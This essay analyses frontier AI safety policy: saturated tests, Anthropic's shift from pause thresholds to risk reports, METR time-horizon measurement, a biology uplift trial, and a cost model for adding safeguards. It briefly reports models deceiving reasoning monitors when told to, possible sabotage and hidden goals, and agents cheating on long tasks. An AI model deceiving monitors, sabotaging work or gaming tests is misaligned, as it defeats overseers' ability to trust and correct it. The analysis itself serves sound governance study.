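Such a rule would often be wrong. In the earlier example, 95 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones passed the saturated test, so a developer that applies a safeguard to every model that passes would restrict between seven and eight harmless models for each dangerous one. That is reasonable if the safeguard is a filter that imposes little burden. Halting every model that passes could also be justified if the potential harm is large enough, but the developer would need to argue from the size of the harm and the likelihood of danger. Being unable to rule out danger would not be a sufficient reason, because that will soon be true of nearly every strong model.

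Competition makes it even harder to halt. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Companies have also revised their rules as the most demanding requirements came closer to applying. Anthropic restructured its policy before it reached the higher levels, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework while Astra's status was still open. A revision may well improve a policy, but a company has not really accepted its rules if it expects to revise them before they constrain it.

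OpenAI's partial pause on Astra suggests a more workable way to stop. The engineers knew what they had to build before each job could restart, and a pause that ends when they have built it is much easier to bear than one that ends when scientists agree on a threshold. Anthropic could not have paused this way for SL5, since nobody knows how to build it.

Adding safeguards may not resolve the doubt when the danger is that a model could deceive its monitors. A filter against weapons advice can work however much biology the model knows, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the model cannot deceive it. Google could not rule out a capability close to this for Argon, and OpenAI has shown that Astra can sometimes deceive such a monitor when told to. Another monitor of the same kind adds little in these cases. The developer needs protections that would hold even if the model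 were trying to get round them, such as isolated machines and tight limits on what the model can reach. These are practical during testing but much harder to maintain for a product whose users want it to browse the web and run their software. Under the precautionary rule, a developer that cannot provide them should not release the model, but none of the three companies has yet withheld one on that ground alone.

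## The case for replacing fixed thresholds with overall risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its implied promise to stop on its own if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed, and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models instead. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, led this rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The fullest defence of the change is his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), in which he speaks for himself and not for the company.

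### Why Karnofsky gave up on fixed thresholds

The original plan assumed that a model would cross a recognisable threshold. A careful company would then add safeguards and take its evidence to governments and rivals, who would act too. The threshold had to come early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade people. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to do both. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it was still in the grey zone on biological risk, and he expects companies to stay there for a long time.

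A company that stopped alone in the grey zone would have little evidence to justify its alarm. Karnofsky thinks that most people would see it as "crying wolf" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose a joint slowdown, so a company that falls behind may lose its influence over any such agreement.

These are predictions about politics, and Karnofsky offers no example of a pause that backfired. In a comment on the essay, I.M.J. McInnis objects that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, when its leaders could build support for a pause by calling it possible and desirable. Karnofsky told another commenter that he does not think a race is inevitable, but that what Anthropic can do about it depends heavily on circumstances.

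Karnofsky has better evidence for his claim that impossible commitments distort planning, because he watched it happen. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was demanding but achievable. To meet it, researchers built filters against weapons advice, and many teams cooperated to run them, answer complaints and grant exemptions. The next level was generally understood to mean protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon. He also felt pressure to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would trigger a pause. He compares the problem to running, where someone trying for a personal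 record will finish faster than someone trying for a world record.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes that he repeatedly warned Anthropic employees that security against state attackers was unachievable, and that they dismissed him. Karnofsky had also doubted that companies could achieve it, at least if powerful AI came soon, but he assumed that they would refuse to make promises they could not keep.

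### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

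| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
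| Sabotaging important work, such as the training of later models | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Argue strongly that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish reviewed reports | Argue strongly that neither states, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

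SL4, the RAND security standard just below SL5, would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, though it guarantees neither. It doesn't say whether it expects to meet those on new weapons or automated research.

The old promise always included an exception. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could also do so if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. To use the exception in version 2.2, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government for regulation.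 These earlier versions started from strict future safeguards that Anthropic might relax if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it can change but will publicly grade itself on. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, but the evidence is modest because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

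### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Under version 3.0 it covers all the company's public models, and any internal ones that could pose significant further risks. In it, Anthropic has to:

- explain which catastrophic threats it assessed and how its models could contribute to them;
- present test results and other evidence about what the models can do and how they behave;
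- describe its safeguards and how well they work;
- assess the risk that remains from each threat, including whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry;
- give an overall assessment of risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it;
- review what has happened since the last report, including weakened safeguards, new internal models and missed Roadmap goals.

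Thresholds therefore remain, but mostly as something to report on. This is an advantage when a test saturates, because a developer can acknowledge that a model may have enough biological knowledge to be dangerous and still argue that the risk is low because its filters work. The report also covers models that only employees use. Williams and Freund note that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

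But a risk report does not supply the evidence that a saturated test no longer provides. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the first report, from February 2026. He accepted its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, but mainly because the model was not yet good enough to hide dangerous goals from its testers. This argument also relies on the model's inability, and he expects it to weaken as models improve.

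Gradual change is also easier to overlook without a fixed threshold. Chris Painter of METR warned TIME of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes a small step of this kind. In August, after security incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Its staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Readers could at least see the change, but the policy does not require any action in response.

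### What follows if the risk is high

No finding in a risk report automatically stops a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. A commenter, Yoav Tzfati, pointed out that the two executives must explain whether the benefits outweigh the risks but don't have to act on the answer.

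The rules are stricter if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and wants to continue partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

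Anthropic promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that meant roughly a model that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before proceeding. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it must match their precautions.

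Mowshowitz thinks a third situation is most likely, in which a close rival has worse safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy would also let Anthropic continue if it were the first to reach a dangerous capability.

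In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two listed situations. This is a statement of intent that leaves the decision with the company.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

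Much of the press thought Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that the change was not a U-turn and that stopping would not help anyone.

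Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he never saw a voluntary pause as one of its core goals. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that it had. He quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. Hubinger answers that he was describing what the text required, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka compares this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is fair, because anyone who cites a promise as reassurance should also mention that it can be revised.

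It is harder to establish who relied on the promise. A commenter, aysja, says that people made career decisions because of it, while Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In an earlier post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gives some specifics. He accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit safety-minded people and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

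Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the company's text and many statements by its employees in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he thought showed poor judgement. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying that the aim had been to test commitments that governments could later write into law.

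Thomas also said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. In May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the old promise. A company can reasonably debate a rule while following it, but outsiders deciding whether to trust Anthropic that spring could not tell from the policy how unsettled the promise was.

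None of this means that Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka himself calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for having adopted it. Williams and Freund also prefer an open change. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the exception, it would have had an incentive to understate how much its own models added to the risk. The lasting damage is that Anthropic's future promises will be harder to trust. Mowshowitz now refuses to call anything in the policy a commitment, and a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's precautions has reason to be just as wary.

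### Who decides whether the argument is strong

Under the new policy, Anthropic judges whether its own argument for safety is strong enough. Mowshowitz adds that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, and that a company that wants badly enough to release a model can always persuade itself. Karnofsky agrees that the wording of a policy cannot make a report good. He relies on employees who take the risks seriously and on outsiders who compare companies' reports. He fears that staff who find a rigid rule unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

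Outsiders can compare only the information companies disclose. Outside review is important because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 required this review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers would see an almost complete report, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, but they could not block a release.

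Karnofsky defends the high bar by arguing that few organisations had the expertise without also having close ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company could not easily rebut an unreasonable review without revealing secrets. He admits that the requirement should ideally apply earlier. Anthropic has since partly addressed the criticism. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers, and by version 3.4 the company also had to disclose every redaction in the public report. However, the Trust can ask for a private review, so the public may not learn the result.

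Williams and Freund suggested two further steps that Anthropic could take regardless of what its rivals do. It could promise a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, and it could require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

### What applies while a harder test is unfinished

The objection most relevant to saturated tests comes from aysja, who argues that if nobody can measure the risk well, no company can know it is acting safely, and that this is a reason for more caution. Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by removing the threshold at which it would have had to stop. Karnofsky answers that a stricter policy is not necessarily safer, and that he would see it differently if pausing were clearly the best way to reduce risk.

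His answer works against an automatic pause, which would halt many harmless models for each dangerous one. It works less well against the general precautionary rule in version 2.2, because the company could have kept that rule for every safeguard it can build and made an exception only for pauses.

Version 3.0 settles the matter for known kinds of biological weapons, because Anthropic will keep safeguards of at least ASL-3 strength while researchers argue over the tests. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic promises wider coverage at the same strength, but not the stronger protection it recommends to the industry. For sabotage and automated research, Anthropic mostly promises to report and to pursue its Roadmap goals, and it decides for itself what else a model needs.

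One provision limits this freedom by requiring Anthropic to keep to its description of a safeguard in a risk report or disclose any noteworthy change. It therefore can't drop a filter between reports without disclosing it, but it doesn't have to add one when a new model saturates a test. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish an analysis of how that model changes the risk. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model poses significant new risks, and employees may be using the model throughout.

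Karnofsky has a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks a company should pause alone. Habryka asked him to publish it, and Karnofsky has said he may adapt it for the public, though he doubts he could define the circumstances precisely enough for a commitment. Even a non-binding list would let outsiders compare a later decision with what the policy's main author had thought beforehand.

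## How long harder tests take, and when waiting for them pays

All three courses leave a model running under some safeguards while researchers build the harder test, so it matters how long that takes. OpenAI's hacking tests for Astra took under four weeks to build, while the best biology test so far took more than a year.

### The laboratory trial

That test is the trial Anthropic supported and found ambiguous. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Righetti, who had called for such an experiment in 2024, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

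The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. They then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

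The participants' five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, had nobody to ask, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Other results leaned toward the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers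 estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based written and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

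So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could not measure the effect well. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, as an attacker would.

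The available models changed during the trial, which began in June with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, for the last twelve sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic says a main reason such studies leave it uncertain is that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

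Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He doesn't think money is the obstacle, because written tests cost similar amounts (an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). People who can run such a trial are harder to find than money. He expects later trials of novices to go faster, and adding another model to a trial costs little. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is less clear what counts as success.

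### METR's time-horizon tasks

METR has had a similar problem with its software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its researchers estimate this by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve of success against length. The tasks must include some the model fails, because results from a model that solves nearly all of them don't put a useful upper limit on its ability.

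METR published its first estimates in March 2025. Ten months later, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks came from a collection it already had, and it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long ones. Even so, the enlargement lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

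The improvement did not last, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026) explained a correction to its statistical method that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

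The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that there is plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter pass rate would let METR keep comparing models for longer. A stricter rate is less useful for judging danger, at least where an attacker can try again, because a hacker whose AI breaks into a network on every second attempt doesn't need it to be reliable.

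In November METR raised the old upper limit by using much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also tried having models design new evaluations, but its staff did not judge any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, AI progress is making tests obsolete faster, and models are not much help in designing new ones.

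Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate, because someone has to do them. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take weeks off for it. Suppose METR wanted a test that took ten months to build and then stayed useful for a year. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about seventyfold in those 22 months, from 27 hours to nearly 1,900. The longest tasks would then need to take a person most of a working year, and a single attempt would cost over $90,000.

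The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's estimated horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is more than four months of progress at the current pace, which would matter a lot to a company that had set its threshold at a particular horizon.

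### How test times compare with release times

| Work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Running METR's existing tasks on one new model | at least 1–2 weeks |
| OpenAI's hacking tests for Astra | under 4 weeks |
| Laboratory sessions in the biology trial | 8 weeks |
| First enlargement of METR's task set | about 10 months |
| From that enlargement to the much longer tasks | about 10 months |
| The whole biology trial | over a year |

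METR was also working on other projects during both ten-month periods, so a dedicated team might have been quicker. Studies inside a company also take time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Companies release new models faster than most of these tests can be completed. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, and Righetti counted four new frontier models during the biology trial. He says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Companies can run an existing test in that time but can rarely build a new one.

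Righetti therefore proposes running trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year, independently of model releases. Companies would keep using quick tests for each model, and the trials would show whether those tests still reflected what people could do with AI in practice.

### When safeguards now beat waiting

Whether to wait depends on more than the length of the test. Suppose that a developer has released a model in the grey zone and expects a decisive test in T months. The other quantities are:

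- p, the chance that the model is dangerous;
- H, the harm it does each month if it is dangerous and has no new safeguards;
- r, the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent;
- c, what the safeguards cost each month, including the harmless work they block;
- F, the one-off cost of setting them up.

After the test, the developer keeps or adds safeguards if the model is dangerous and runs it without them if it is harmless. The two courses therefore differ only in what happens before the result and in whether the developer pays the set-up cost unnecessarily. Their expected costs are:

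Safeguards now: F + cT + p(1 − r)HT

Waiting: pHT + pF

Waiting saves the monthly cost but leaves all of the harm, and the developer pays F later only if the model turns out to be dangerous. Subtracting one line from the other shows that safeguards now are better if

T(prH − c) > (1 − p)F

The left side is the net benefit of one month's protection multiplied by the number of months. The right side is the set-up cost the developer can expect to waste by acting early.

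Here is an example with invented numbers, in any unit of cost. Let p = 0.1, r = 0.8, H = 100, c = 2 and F = 30. Each month of protection prevents an expected harm of 8 and costs 2, for a net benefit of 6. The expected waste is 0.9 × 30 = 27. Dividing 27 by 6 gives 4.5, so the developer should act now if the test will take more than four and a half months. The answer is very sensitive to p:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Net benefit of a month's protection | Act now if the test takes longer than |
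|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4 | never |
| 5% | 2 | 14.3 months |
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 14 | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 38 | about 12 days |

At 2%, the safeguards cost more each month than the harm they prevent, so waiting is better however long the test takes. The cut-off is c divided by rH, which is 2.5% here.

With these numbers and a 10% chance of danger, a developer should wait for a four-week hacking test but not for a year-long biology trial. People who disagree about waiting may therefore agree about the danger but have different tests in mind. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra immediately, even though its tests took less than four weeks. With the invented figures, acting that soon would make sense only if the chance of danger was about a third or more, but a company that thought the possible harm was much larger would act at a lower chance.

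The set-up cost also matters a lot. If F is zero, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above the cut-off, however soon the test is due. This is the best argument for Righetti's advice that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. He says recent filters against weapons advice probably took teams of engineers months to develop, but a company that already has a filter can add it to its next model fairly cheaply. If the safeguards take three months to build, the break-even point in the example falls from 4.5 months to 3.6, because a harmless model incurs fewer months of filter costs before the test clears it.

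All of these are costs to society. A developer that pays for the safeguards but bears only part of the harm will prefer to wait longer.

Nobody knows p or H well, but a trial can help with both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the biology trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, H for such a model would be about as large as the expected monthly harm from such outbreaks today. The forecasters' estimates of the risk also moved closer together after they saw the actual results and one another's forecasts.

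H is also an average, which for a pandemic would combine many months in which nothing happens with a very small chance of an enormous loss. A company that waits six months without an incident therefore learns very little about whether it was right to wait.

### If the test is imperfect

The rule assumes that the test is conclusive, but the biology trial could miss a dangerous model. Suppose that a dangerous model is one that triples a novice's odds of success, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, and that the trial would clear 95% of harmless models. If 1,000 models each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the trial would on average clear 27 of the 100 dangerous ones and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. A cleared model would then have a 27 in 882, or 3.1%, chance of being dangerous.

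That is a large fall from 10%, but it is still above the 2.5% cut-off. After the same result, a developer that already has the safeguards in place should keep them, while one that would still have to set them up should carry on without them unless the next test is more than five years away. If "dangerous" means only doubling the odds, the chance after a clear result is 7%, and the developer without safeguards should add them if the next test will take more than about eight months.

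A test may also be inconclusive. If a three-month test has a 50% chance of this, and the developer has to start again each time, the average wait is six months. In the original example, that delay is long enough to make acting better than waiting.

Trials can overestimate or underestimate what a determined person could do with AI. Righetti warns that they may underestimate it because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Outsiders may also spend months building better tools around a model after its release.

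Software tests may overestimate ability, because their tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with figures from inside the companies. He estimates that AI completes real tasks with 80% success when they take about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview reached four hours at the same success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which is fast progress but well short of a 27-hour horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June also describes runs on long tasks that looked successful but in which the agent had cheated.

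Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. A company's own researchers know their code and work much faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company. An outside attacker may be closer to METR's newcomers.

### If a newer model arrives first

When a test takes a year and models last a few months, the result arrives too late for the model that prompted it. Whether to add safeguards then depends on whether their benefit over the model's life covers the cost of setting them up. In the example, they bring a net benefit of 6 a month and cost 30 to set up, so they take five months to break even. A model used for two and a half months would recover only half the setup cost.

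But companies rarely build safeguards for a single model. If the same filter works on the successor, using it for two such models is enough to cover the set-up cost, and it covers the cost sooner if the successor is more likely to be dangerous. Deciding for a whole line of models therefore makes more sense. A developer that considers each model separately could conclude every time that safeguards aren't worth it for such a short period, and never add them.

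A late result can still be useful, though mainly if it is alarming. If novices succeed at a dangerous task with an older model, a stronger model from the same company will probably help them at least as much, but if they fail, the stronger model might still help them succeed. The biology trial's result was of the second, less useful kind. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about seven times that of Opus 4, one of the models that participants had from the start. Those tasks don't measure skill in biology, but a gap that large makes it unwise to apply the trial's result to Opus 4.6.

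### If the harm is irreversible

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to choose when one option is irreversible and better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of natural areas that developers might destroy for good. If developers leave such an area alone this year, they can learn more about its value and still develop it next year, but once they develop it, they can't use what they learn later to change the decision. Keeping the choice open therefore has extra value, which economists call option value, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

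Irreversibility can be an argument for waiting or for acting now. Money spent on setting up safeguards can't be recovered even if the model proves harmless, and the rule already includes this loss as (1 − p)F. But the rule leaves out any harm that continues after the test, because it assumes that the developer can fully protect a dangerous model as soon as the result is in. The developer can't do that if someone has stolen the weights in the meantime.

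Suppose the model has a 2% chance of being stolen in each month without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent the theft. Suppose also that a stolen dangerous model would keep doing harm that safeguards could have prevented, and that this would last for 24 months after the test. Each month of waiting then adds 0.02 × 24 × 8 = 3.84 to the expected harm. The net benefit of a month's protection rises from 6 to 9.84, and the break-even point falls from 4.5 months to about 2.7.

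Righetti makes the same distinction. He thinks companies might tolerate a few months of higher risk between trials if misuse is unlikely and they can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. A company can usually do that while the model stays on its own computers, but not after publishing the weights for anyone to download, so the time to wait for the test is before publication.

### If safeguards are hard to lift

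The rule also assumes that the developer drops the safeguards as soon as the test clears the model, but the developer may be slow to do so. Staff may not want to be responsible for removing a protection shortly before something goes wrong, and governments or customers may have come to expect the safeguards. If unnecessary safeguards stay in place for another year, the expected waste in the example rises from 27 to 48.6, and the developer should act early only if the test will take more than 8.1 months.

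A pause is an extreme case. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 of harm a month, and a pause would prevent all of it but cost 20 a month. The pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 20%. At 10%, a developer could reasonably refuse to pause and still add a filter.

For ordinary safeguards, the developer can reduce the problem by settling in advance which test result would lead it to remove them and who would decide. If this cut the delay from a year to two months, the break-even point would fall from 8.1 months to 5.1.

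## Why developers may favour tests that postpone costly safeguards

The rule for when to act is based on costs and benefits to society as a whole. But the developer makes the decision, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### Who pays and who is harmed

In the earlier example, a dangerous model does 100 of harm a month. Suppose the developer bears only 20 of that, through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but pays the full cost of the safeguards. At a 10% chance of danger, a month of protection would save the developer 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 on average and cost it 2. It would lose 0.4 for every month of early protection, so it never acts early, however long the test takes.

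| Chance that the model is dangerous | Society should act now if the test takes longer than | The developer will act now if the test takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3 months | never |
| 10% | 4.5 months | never |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 20 months |
| 50% | about 12 days | 2.5 months |

The developer never acts early if the chance of danger is below 12.5%, whereas the threshold for society is 2.5%. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because users bear some of the cost of a filter when it blocks their harmless requests. But even if the developer bore only half the monthly cost, at a 10% chance of danger it would act early only if the test would take more than 45 months.

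The developer in this example would still protect a model it knew to be dangerous, because each month of protection would save it 16 and cost 2, and it would recover the set-up cost in just over two months. It benefits from doubt about the danger, so it has a reason to prefer tests that leave the doubt in place or settle it in the model's favour.

A developer has a stronger reason to favour tests that delay action when the action is a pause. In the earlier example, pausing cost 20 a month and prevented 100 of harm if the model was dangerous. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm would avoid a loss of 20 by pausing, which only equals the cost. It would gain nothing even if it were certain of the danger, so it has no financial reason to find out whether the model is dangerous.

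### How testing can lean towards reassurance

These incentives can affect the result without anyone faking a score, because a developer usually has several tests to choose from and the choice alone can make a large difference. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, their errors are independent, and the developer accepts clearance from any one of them. All three catch the model only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, so the developer clears it about 66% of the time. Real tests tend to share weaknesses, so the actual figure would probably be between 30% and 66%.

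If the developer required clearance from all three tests, a dangerous model would get through less than 3% of the time. But if each test also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, nearly half of the harmless models would be denied clearance. A developer therefore has a good reason not to let one bad result decide the outcome. The risk is that, when it weighs the results together, it gives the most weight to whichever test cleared the model.

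Results can also depend on which version of a test a developer uses. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI used one in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hidden the improvement. But SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so this is poor evidence that OpenAI chose the easier one for its own benefit.

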